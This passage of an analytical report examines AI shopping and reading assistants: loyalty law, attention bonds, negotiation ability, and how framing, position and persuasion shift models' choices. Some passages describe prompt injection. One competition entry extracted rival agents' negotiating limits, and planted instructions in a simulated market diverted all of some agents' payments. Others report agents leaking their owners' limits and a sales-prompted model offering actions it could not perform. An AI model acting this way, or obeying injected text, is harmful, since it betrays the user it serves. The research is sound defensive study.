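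A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the assistant itself can't owe anybody loyalty, though its operator might. The operator could reply that it only supplies a tool and that the user is the one acting, much as the Ninth Circuit reasoned about Perplexity's shopping agent. That would be harder to argue if the operator had advertised an assistant that negotiates on its owner's behalf.

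The UK Supreme Court's August 2025 ruling in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* shows how much can depend on whether an intermediary owes its customer a duty of loyalty. Three people had bought used cars on credit. The dealers arranged the loans and took commissions from the lenders, and the buyers knew little or nothing about these commissions. The court held that the dealers owed the buyers no duty of loyalty, because each dealer was openly selling its own car and had never undertaken to put the buyer first. Without that duty, the buyers couldn't recover the commissions as bribes.

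One of the three, Marcus Johnson, still won under the Consumer Credit Act, which lets courts remedy unfair relationships between lenders and borrowers. The dealer's commission was about a quarter of his loan and 55 per cent of the total charge for credit, and nobody had told him of the dealer's commercial tie to the lender. The court awarded him the commission of £1,650.95, plus interest. So a hidden commission can be unlawful even when the person who takes it owes the buyer no loyalty, but the buyer must then show that the whole relationship with the lender was unfair.

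*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a customer borrows from the shop while she is there, from a "bring-your-own" agent, which she takes from shop to shop. A shop's own assistant resembles a car dealer, and few people would expect it to send them to a competitor. A bring-your-own assistant is closer to a broker, and the case for giving it a duty of loyalty to its user is much stronger.

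Pasquale and Carter worry about assistants that appear to belong to the user but serve someone else. Firms that want people's data could jointly build such agents and promote them in app stores until they crowd out loyal ones. They see a precedent in search engines, which let paid results become harder to distinguish from unpaid ones. They discuss licensing agents, imposing a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty) on them, and supporting agents from public bodies or non-profits such as Consumer Reports. They also mention a European model rule under which consumers would be told of conflicts of interest before they start using an agent, but doubt that consumers would read the notice. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act likewise relies on disclosure and would allow commissions.

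A ban on commissions would also disadvantage poorer users. Shahidi and colleagues think competition could push assistants towards being free and fully funded by advertising, as search engines are. An operator that can't take money from sellers has to charge its users more, and people who can't afford the best model will bargain with a weaker one.

### Attention bonds

Offers of payment for attention can be a nuisance if the user has to spend time deciding which to accept. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes the attention bond, a solution for junk email that would suit personal assistants well.

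Suppose the user sets her bond at 50 cents. People and publishers on her approved list can write to her for free. When any other publisher's agent sends a message, the assistant holds it and asks for the bond. If the agent deposits 50 cents with an independent third party, the assistant delivers the message. If the user reads it and decides it wasn't worth her time, she may keep the money. Otherwise, the sender gets it back.

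The sender has to consider how the recipient will react. Let *q* be the probability that she finds the message worthwhile, *b* the bond, and *g* the sender's average gain from a delivered message. The sender loses the bond with probability 1 − *q*, so sending is profitable only if *g* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b*. Suppose *g* is 10 cents and *b* is 50 cents. A publisher that writes only to people likely to be interested, with *q* at 0.9, loses 5 cents of bond per message on average, for a net gain of 5 cents. A bulk sender with *q* at 0.02 loses 49 cents of bond per message on average, so it should not send.

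A filter judges a message by its text, which the sender can polish. With a bond, senders risk losing money if they ignore what they already know about how well the message fits the user. A bond should also hold up better against a publisher that tests a hundred wordings on the assistant's model, provided that the user decides whether the sender forfeits the bond after seeing what the message was worth.

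Loder and colleagues show that a bond can leave recipients better off than a filter that costs nothing and makes no mistakes. Suppose a message would waste 20 cents' worth of the user's time but bring the publisher $1. The filter would block it. With a bond, the publisher sends the message and forfeits 50 cents to the user, who is 30 cents better off after accounting for her time. The publisher still gains 50 cents.

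Nothing stops a greedy user from keeping every bond. The careful publisher would then lose 40 cents on each message and stop writing, so the user would miss messages she wanted. An operator could deal with this by publishing how often its assistants return bonds. The operator should not keep any of the forfeited money, because it would then profit from letting in bad messages.

Fake users are another problem. Someone who set up 1,000 assistants to collect 50-cent bonds could make $500 from one mailing. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make false identities harder to detect, and discuss ways of proving that an account belongs to a unique person. These would help, but they add cost and raise privacy concerns.

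A bond also shows only that the sender can afford it. If 2 per cent of recipients open an account and each new customer is worth $100 to the bank, a message brings in $2 on average, so a 50-cent bond won't deter the bank. The credit union may send nothing. The user loses nothing by reading the bank's message for 50 cents, but she could lose $125 if the payment also moved the bank's account up the list. The bond should therefore get the message read without affecting the ranking.

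### What a better negotiator is worth

When the two sides haggle over an offer, the outcome depends heavily on how well the assistant negotiates. Suppose the user would pay up to $12 a month for a finance magazine, and the publisher would accept as little as $6. These are their reservation prices, the worst terms each would still accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the negotiation determines how they divide the $6 difference.

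*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an office market in December 2025 in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend, and it posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them. The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners then exchanged the goods.

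Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in parallel. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are substantial differences given the median price of $12. In one case, the same person sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 with Opus as the selling agent and $38 with Haiku.

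The people with the weaker model hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, Anthropic can't rule out that some of them did notice. Still, a user who sees only one result has even less to go on than these participants, who saw all four.

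Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar gaps among older models from several companies. They paired nine models as buyers and sellers of cars, electronics and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and the buyer always opened the negotiation. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, played both sides, the buyer got 6.1 per cent off the retail price. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0 per cent and the average payment rose by about 2 per cent.

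The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Discounts varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyer models facing a GPT-3.5 seller, but by up to 14.9 points across seller models facing a GPT-3.5 buyer. If that holds generally, a user can't fully protect herself by paying for a better assistant, because the publisher's choice of model matters more than hers. In Project Deal, a stronger model was worth about the same to a buyer as to a seller, which is more encouraging.

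Users can't easily make up for a weak model by telling it to be tough. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. But more elaborate instructions can matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated about 120,000 times over used goods, leases and jobs.

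Friendly agents reached more deals but got less from each one. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made. A user with thirty guides to choose from loses little when one negotiation fails, so she has less need for an agent that agrees readily. The best all-round entry wrote out its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before it negotiated. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked near the top on almost every measure. A publisher can afford to develop instructions like these and test them over thousands of negotiations, whereas most users will type a sentence or two.

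### Leaked limits and first numbers

The entry that claimed the most value for itself in the competition did so through prompt injection rather than by arguing well. It made opposing agents reveal their negotiating positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation. The opposing agents rated it among the worst 4 per cent to deal with, but that may not matter to a publisher that negotiates with a user only once.

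A seller can often learn a buyer's limit just by asking the buyer's assistant. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a set of tests for loyalty, includes the same problem with the roles reversed. An agent is selling a used Honda for $15,000, and the owner has told it never to reveal that she would take $12,000. The buyer starts by asking for her lowest price, and an honest answer could cost her $3,000. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), two small OpenAI models revealed their limits early in this way, while people negotiating over the same range settled near the middle.

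Zhu and colleagues told their buyers not to reveal the budget unless necessary. Many revealed it anyway when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price because the seller had raised its demand to match. Buyers also revealed their budgets through their behaviour, accepting sooner when the budget was larger. The average discount was almost 9 points smaller at the largest budgets than at the smallest. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its budget in 11.8 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but a cheap assistant may still run on a small model.

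Even an opening offer can reveal a buyer's limit if richer buyers open higher. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), researchers trained a seller to find out which of three buyers had the most to spend. To make the task hard enough, they had every buyer open at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price regardless of budget. A personal assistant could adopt the same rule to protect its user. It could also keep her limit from the model that talks to the publisher, so that model couldn't leak it. A separate model would store her limit of $12 for the magazine and authorise offers of $6, then $7, then $8.

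The first number in a negotiation also tends to pull the final price towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o played both buyer and seller in a negotiation over an apartment. When the seller opened at $2,550, they settled at $2,150. When it opened at $2,850, they settled at $2,400, so a $300 higher opening price led the buyer to pay $250 more. In 32 of 50 cases that the researchers examined closely, the buyer was more satisfied after the inflated opening, despite paying more. The reasoning model o1 resisted anchoring better and got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of the 50 cases.

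Anchoring can work in the user's favor if her assistant makes the first offer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports lower average prices when the buyer did so. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained on many negotiations learned to open very low and concede slowly. In one example, it had $56 to spend on an item that had cost the seller $23.24, and it paid $30. But a publisher can train its agent in the same way. An assistant may also fail to compare offers, since agents in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace tended to accept the first one they received.

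Bargaining also takes time. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents negotiating supply contracts agreed in at least 98 per cent of cases and realised about 95 per cent of the possible gains. They needed about three rounds, while a perfectly rational pair would have needed one or two, and when the researchers counted the loss from delay, only about two-thirds of the gains remained. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent loses little by waiting, so it can start early and outwait the other side. This works better for booking next summer's holiday rental than for getting an article the user wants to read now.

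If the user has to approve every step, some of the gains may disappear. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that advised them, coached them or negotiated for them. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own. When it only advised or coached, people often changed or ignored what it suggested. There is suggestive evidence that individuals did better when they let it negotiate.

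For now an assistant often has nothing to negotiate, because most online purchases have a fixed price, as Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* points out. Haggling is more common on second-hand marketplaces and in wholesale trade. A publisher that has never haggled with readers could start once assistants make it easy, but it might also refuse, since a discount given to one assistant could soon spread to all of them.

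### Keeping the adviser and the seller apart

An agent that bargains hard for a publisher does nothing wrong as long as everyone knows whose side it is on. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a preprint from November, builds on this idea by proposing separate agents for buyers and sellers. A general assistant such as ChatGPT would keep advising the buyer, with no reason to favour any merchant and complete freedom to recommend buying nothing. A company that wants to sell would run its own agent with an openly commercial role, access to verified facts about the company's products, and the tools to carry out its offers.

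This would make the legal position clearer, since each agent would have one principal. It would also make claims easier to discount, because an assistant that knows it is talking to the bank's representative can judge everything it hears in light of the bank's record and motives. That is harder when a sales pitch is part of a magazine article.

Tannenbaum's own experiment gives a reason not to make an adviser sell as well. He gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five shopping problems, once with instructions to be a truthful assistant and once with instructions to be a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, while the assistant version did so in two. The sales version made a clear and correct choice in three cases, no more than the assistant version did. It also offered to do things it could not do, such as shipping a cable, in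 four cases, compared with two for the assistant version. When one customer said he might outgrow his office after six months, the sales version recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower.

Five cases can't establish how often this happens, and Tannenbaum has an interest in the answer because his company has commercial ties to Javo, a specialised sales agent of the kind he recommends. He cites his own study of Javo on 100 websites, in which it turned 21.6 per cent more of the visitors who engaged with it into customers than a leading general model did. That result is good for merchants, but it doesn't show whether the extra customers bought the right thing, although the study also tracked returns and complaints.

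Separate labels would not be enough if the same company earned money from both agents. Suppose an operator runs a neutral adviser and also charges shops for each sale its labelled sales agents close. The operator could then earn a fee whenever the adviser sends a user to one of those agents, which gives it the same motive as taking the commission directly. The adviser's income would have to be independent of what the user buys.

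The adviser would also still have to read what the seller's agent sends, and Wang and colleagues found that such text can sway even an assistant that is supposed to work only for the user. Even if the seller's agent identifies itself clearly to the adviser, that won't help the user if the adviser then repeats the agent's arguments as independent advice.

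## Do framing and sales talk change what assistants choose?

The text that swayed GPT-5 in Wang and colleagues' experiment contained instructions for the assistant. Most sales talk contains no instructions, but it may call a product popular, put the good news first, or appear near the top of the page because someone paid for the position. If none of this affects assistants, they don't need to shut out advocacy, and filtering it would only deprive users of the facts in the pitch. If it affects them a lot, an assistant that listens to advocates needs more than a sound theory of how to discount them.

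Most of the evidence comes from simulated shops, where researchers can change one detail of a page and leave the rest alone.

### Position, price and tags in a simulated shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. A model gets a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, is told to choose a good one for a typical person, and puts one in the basket. The products were Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category the researchers generated 500 scenarios. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached three kinds of tag at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement), and a warning that only a few were left. Because the tags were assigned at random, product quality can't explain their effects.

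The analysis used a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score based on its position, tags, price and reviews, and the chance of choosing a product is proportional to *e* raised to its score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of choosing the product by about 2.9. The tag would therefore raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) to 24.3 per cent (odds of about 2.9 to 9).

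The table shows how often each model would pick such a product after one change. Allouah and colleagues give the figures for the two tags and the rating, and the others follow from their coefficients.

| Change to a product picked 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
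| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Top row with a "Sponsored" tag | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

Much of the models' behaviour was sensible. All three preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, and they reacted to price about as strongly as human shoppers do. A "Sponsored" tag made them less likely to choose a product, by about as much as a 10 per cent price rise would. The low-stock warning had no clear effect on two of the models and made Gemini less likely to choose the product.

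The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. Sellers buy sponsored places to appear near the top of the page. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the gain from moving up a row outweighed the penalty for the label by so much that an advertiser that labelled its ad would still roughly double its sales. The two nearly cancelled out only with Gemini. The penalty also gives publishers a reason to drop the label wherever nobody enforces it, because a finance site that discloses its commission will do worse than one that doesn't.

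The "Overall Pick" tag helped a product far more than the "Sponsored" tag hurt it. A seller with the "Overall Pick" tag could have raised its price by 92 per cent and still been chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 as often as without the tag. The equivalent figures were 65 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 138 per cent for Gemini. The tag was meaningless in the experiment, but the models had no information that would have revealed this, and in a real shop an endorsement may well reflect quality. The result therefore shows how heavily the models rely on the shop's endorsement. Whether they should depends on how the shop awards its endorsements, which an assistant can rarely check.

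The effect of position is harder to justify, and the models didn't agree on which position was best. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini the right-hand half of the page. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, where it would choose it 4.5 per cent of the time. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped, and the effect persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list. Telling them to prioritise price worked better. It made them more sensitive to price and reduced the influence of the endorsement, though some of the position effect remained.

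The models also got easy choices wrong. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a different product 28.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15 per cent. Larger differences in rating reduced these errors substantially.

### What sellers gained by rewriting a description

In the savings example, the finance site tries many openings for its guide. Allouah and colleagues tested a simpler version of this, with only one attempt. They first ran 200 trials per category to see how often each model bought each product. Then they picked one product and gave another AI model its listing, a screenshot of the page and the sales shares of its rivals. That model rewrote the description to appeal to the buyer, with instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

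When a product's description was rewritten, its share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and model, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9 to 23.6 points, and the largest was for a phone cover with Gemini as the buyer. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results out of 24, so six is good evidence that rewriting sometimes works, and a seller whose first rewrite fails can try another.

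Such gains don't always harm the user. If the old description of a phone cover buried the fact that it fits her phone, a new one that makes this clear helps her. The experiment doesn't separate rewrites that brought out a useful fact from rewrites that only sounded better.

### Short nudges and the comparison with people

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), at the MIT Media Lab and two other universities, studied sales lines more directly. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes their software, ABxLab, which alters a web page before an AI agent sees it. They ran more than 80,000 experiments on 17 models in a realistic web shop. In some of them, they matched the products' ratings, or both ratings and prices, so that the products differed little. They then added a nudge to the page. The nudges appealed to an authority, cited the number of other buyers, claimed scarcity, used negative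 wording or offered an incentive.

The nudges consistently shifted the agents' choices, even between products that were otherwise identical. The same nudges affected people in the comparison group far less.

That comparison sounds worse for the agents than it is, because it covers price, rating and order as well as nudges. A shopper who doesn't react to a lower price on an identical product isn't showing good judgement. Some shoppers who resisted a nudge may also have skimmed past it. But the agents' more thorough reading doesn't explain why an unsupported line should determine what they choose.

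Cherep and colleagues also found that the agents treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule. This fits the ACES result about putting price first, and it offers users some protection, since an agent with firm criteria is harder to nudge. But an assistant that treats a $50 budget as a hard rule will pass over a much better pair of headphones at $51, which the user might have liked to hear about.

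If two products are identical, the user loses nothing when a slogan decides between them. An earlier Media Lab study, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, avoids this problem by using decisions with a measurable payoff. Cues that shifted people's choices only slightly had larger effects on models, improving results in some cases and worsening them in others. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor showing them data on people's choices reliably reduced these effects. Some reasoning models came close to human levels of sensitivity in some configurations, but they did so inconsistently and required substantial computing.

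### The price of a slogan

Another way to tell a harmless tie-break from a harmful bias is to test whether a model still chooses the promoted product when it costs more. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sales line to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 per cent, until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is what the line is worth to the seller. They varied which product had the line and which came first, so that a preference for the first option would not distort the average. They ran 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines.

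At equal prices, the product with the line won at least 95 per cent of the time for six of the lines, but their premiums ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. On $100 headphones, the weakest of the six would cost the user at most $1.60 extra and the strongest at most $21.40. This difference doesn't show up in the many experiments that report only how often a nudge wins.

A line such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may contain real information, and a buyer might reasonably pay something for it. But one of the largest premiums came from pure framing. One product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it, which is the same fact. An assistant that reasoned as the theory of persuasion assumes would pay nothing extra for the first version. The savings guide that mentions the drop in the rate only in its last line uses a similar trick.

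GPT-4o, now an old model, was the only model tested on every sales line. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns the probability of a choice instead of writing text. Most of the lines did not sway it, but the strongest claims about popularity did.

### False claims and first offers in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) let agents talk to sellers, whereas the experiments described so far only gave them a page to read. In this simulated market, built mostly by researchers at Microsoft, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. A customer agent might have to find a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searched for candidates, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers had invented all the customers and businesses, so they could work out how well each purchase served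 the customer.

In the persuasion conditions, some businesses invented awards and credentials to appeal to authority, or crowds of satisfied customers to appeal to social proof. Claude Sonnet 4 was unaffected, but two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, paid more to the businesses that made these claims. Planted instructions had a much larger effect, diverting all payments by those two models and by GPT-4o. The effect of false claims therefore depends heavily on the model, and a user with a free assistant is more likely to have one that is swayed by them.

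Every model, however, showed a severe preference for the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. *PriceBench* (2026), a later test of agents that book things for users, requires a model to pass a check for this bias before measuring its preferences. If a model mostly takes whatever comes first, its choices reveal little about how it weighs price or quality.

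Being quick may be easier for a publisher than being persuasive. If the finance site's agent answers in a tenth of a second and its rivals take two seconds, it could win a place among the three articles without making any argument. An operator could remove that advantage with ordinary software that holds all the replies until a deadline and then passes them to the model in random order. The operator would still have to deal with any effect of a reply's position in the list.

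### Why other researchers find that marketing fails

In May 2026 the economist Alex Imas previewed a result that seems to contradict all this. *Human persuasion tricks may not work on AI agents* (Imas, 2026) reports that most of the techniques firms have spent millions on to attract people's attention and influence their choices don't work on AI agents.

*Agentic Marketing* (Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian, 2026), the registration for this work, explains the design. Two hundred people each make 20 choices between two simple lotteries, one of which is strictly better, such as an even chance of winning $2 and an even chance of winning $1. Half the choices appear in neutral formatting. In the other half, one of five techniques favors the worse lottery: making it more salient, highlighting it, selecting it in advance, obstructing information, or "confirmshaming", which means wording the refusal so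 that people feel foolish for choosing it. Language models then face the same choices. The registry entry contains no results, so the only evidence for the finding so far is a preview without figures or model names.

Sabbah and Acar (2026) come to a similar conclusion in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*. They tested eight common promotions on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models the way they influence people. Scarcity warnings and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects.

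The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of the techniques in the lottery experiment exploit limited attention or reluctance to make an effort, such as a coloured box that catches the eye or a selected option that saves a click. A language model that reads all the text gains little from either. The lines that changed models' choices in ABxLab and in Buecheler and colleagues' experiment were claims about the product, and the human writing that models learn from contains many contexts in which popular or recommended things are better. The ACES results show the same split, since the scarcity warning failed while the endorsement worked very well.

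The lotteries also have a right answer that a model can calculate regardless of the surrounding text, whereas headphones with matching specifications do not. Once the assistant knows how long the user will save, judging the featured savings account is like choosing between lotteries, because $175 is less than $250 however the site describes the account. Choosing the clearest guide to savings accounts is much more like choosing between headphones.

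A technique with inconsistent effects can still do harm. Suppose a crossed-out price raises sales by 10 points with one model and lowers them by 10 with another. Its average effect is zero, so a marketer who has to show every assistant the same page should give it up. But TIME's servers already distinguish between AI companies' crawlers, and a publisher that can do this can show the crossed-out price only to the model with which it raises sales. Sabbah and Acar's advice to concentrate on fundamentals is therefore good for a shop with one page for everybody, but it gives users less reassurance about what to expect.

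### Tests on the models of 2026

Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the exact effect sizes in ACES, Magentic Marketplace and the pricing experiment describe models that few assistants still use. A new version can reverse an effect, as when the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row of the ACES page and the official release favoured the top.

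The general pattern has held up better than the numbers. A later poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports results for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Sponsored tags still lower a product's chances of being chosen, platform endorsements still raise them, and the best position still varies by model. The poster gives the directions of these effects but not their sizes.

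In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested newer models, though on answering questions rather than shopping. They invented small fictional worlds, each with a question and a couple of dozen short documents. The first page of search results held one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was neutral. The researchers swapped the positions of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents and counted how often the model gave the wrong answer. The model could make at most three searches or document openings before answering.

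Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 26 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the ten models showed a detectable effect. In a second version, the models received the full text of all the relevant evidence at once and didn't have to search. The order then made no detectable difference for nine of the ten, including those three. The contrast is large, but the second version also supplied more evidence, so removing the search may not fully explain it.

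The documents the models opened partly explain this. With the misleading document first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 trials, and in those it never chose the wrong answer. In the other 142, it chose the wrong answer 43 per cent of the time. So the order of the results mattered for Opus 5 mainly because it affected what the model read. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, opened the correct document in 193 trials and still chose the wrong answer in 69 per cent of them.

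These results also help explain why models were so steady in the lottery experiment. They saw two lotteries side by side, so they had nothing to search for. An assistant that finds its own articles must decide which results to open, and the publisher's title and summary can influence that decision before the assistant has any facts to check.

How much the model reasons also matters. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with field data on people over 7,000 shopping sessions. The agents inspected more listings than people did and were less likely to skip a listing because it ranked low. Position affected their final choice mostly when reasoning effort was set low. An operator that lowers reasoning effort to save money may therefore give publishers some influence, and the user won't see the setting.

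### From products to articles and songs

Shopping is a convenient setting for studying influence because researchers can measure the effect of a sales line against price. A free article has no price to weigh against a flattering description, so the assistant has a less clear sign of what the user is giving up. If a line about popularity can outweigh a $20 difference between headphones, it may outweigh a large difference in quality between articles. The user also can't recover the time she spends reading a poor article, whereas she may be able to return a purchase.

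On the other hand, an assistant can read an article before recommending it, whereas it can't try on a pair of shoes. The ACES models chose from the listings alone because the simulated shop had no product pages.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested how a model chooses between written sources when it does have the text. GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions by searching the web, and each search gave it up to 10,000 characters from each of five pages. The researchers found 113 usable pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact, so the model could properly cite either. They then replayed each saved search, changing only the order of the two pages or the layout of one, and had GPT-5.4 write the answer again.

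In the original searches, GPT-5.4 cited pages in first place 85.1 per cent of the time and pages in fifth place 42.8 per cent, a gap of 42 points. But when Selvam and Ghosh moved the same page up or down relative to its rival, the difference was only 7.9 points, and in a separate set of pairs it was zero. Much of the original gap probably arose because search engines put better pages first. These smaller differences also agree with what Xiao and Yu found when they supplied the evidence in full, since GPT-5.4 had the text of every result.

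Layout had a clearer effect. The researchers produced two versions of each page with the same facts, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The structured version averaged half a citation more per answer. It was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to appear in the answer at all, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The finance site wants its guide among the three articles, so appearing at all matters most. Headings and lists might get the guide cited more often in an answer that already uses it, without making it more likely to be included.

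Selvam and Ghosh also measured how much the model's choices varied when nothing else changed. When it answered again from exactly the same material, 15 per cent of its decisions on whether to cite a page changed. To test whether a publisher's message mattered by choosing with and without it, an assistant would have to average out variation of this size.

Reading in full may not protect the user from a misleading page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI agents that write research reports, using six combinations of software and model. The researchers put misleading material at the front of the search results, at the back, or spread among them. Placement hardly mattered: the agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2 per cent of cases when the material came first, 64.5 per cent when it came last and 65.5 per cent when it was spread out. A publisher that can't buy the top place may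 still sway such an agent by appearing anywhere in the results with a claim that sounds relevant.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how models choose things to enjoy. The test repeated Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. The new version used 48 freshly generated songs and 13 models. Each agent had an invented background and taste in music. It saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one group, the list showed only the titles. In a second, it also showed how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and in a third, it was sorted by that number.

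The counts made a large difference. Compared with what the same model recommended without counts, recommendations shifted on average about nine times as much as people's choices had when the songs were in random order, and four times as much when the most popular songs came first. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the sorted lists predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did. A song could become a hit because a few early agents happened to choose it.

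The comparison with people is rough because people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The comparison between models is more reliable. Models without extended reasoning moved 2.4 times as far as reasoning models in the random lists and 3.2 times as far in the sorted ones. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, moved more than eight times as far as people had. A user whose assistant runs on a capable reasoning model has less reason to worry about popularity counts, though the counts still influenced such models.

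None of these experiments has a publisher's agent argue that its article or video deserves a place on the user's list. They do suggest that, with a capable assistant, such an agent would gain little from adding headings or from moving up a list that the assistant reads to the end. It would gain more from a title that gets its guide opened, or from a statement that 100,000 savers have used the guide. That statement would be hard to exclude with a strict filter, because it is a factual claim and may be true.

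## Can an assistant learn to reject bad arguments and still accept good ones?

A line about 100,000 savers stays the same however the assistant reacts to it, but a publisher's agent can answer the assistant's doubts and try again. If the finance site's agent is right that the top-ranked guide recommends a closed account, the assistant should drop that guide. If the agent only keeps insisting that its own guide is better, the assistant should leave the ranking alone. The assistant can safely listen to publishers' agents only if it can tell these cases apart.

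### Yielding to a falsehood and refusing a correction

Researchers study this by having one model, the persuader, argue with another, the listener. The listener answers a question, the persuader argues for a different answer, usually over several turns, and the listener answers again. The listener can fail by giving up a right answer for a wrong one, or by keeping a wrong answer after a valid correction. A test has to count both errors, because a listener can easily avoid either one alone.

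Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. A persuader challenges every answer, arguing for a wrong answer where the assistant was right and for the right answer where it was wrong. The selective assistant in the table gives up 10 per cent of its right answers and accepts 80 per cent of the corrections.

| Assistant | Right answers given up (of 60) | Corrections refused (of 40) | Right at the end (of 100) |
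|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Always yields | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Selective | 6 | 8 | 86 |

A test that counted only the first error would rank the stubborn assistant top, although it learned nothing from 40 valid corrections.

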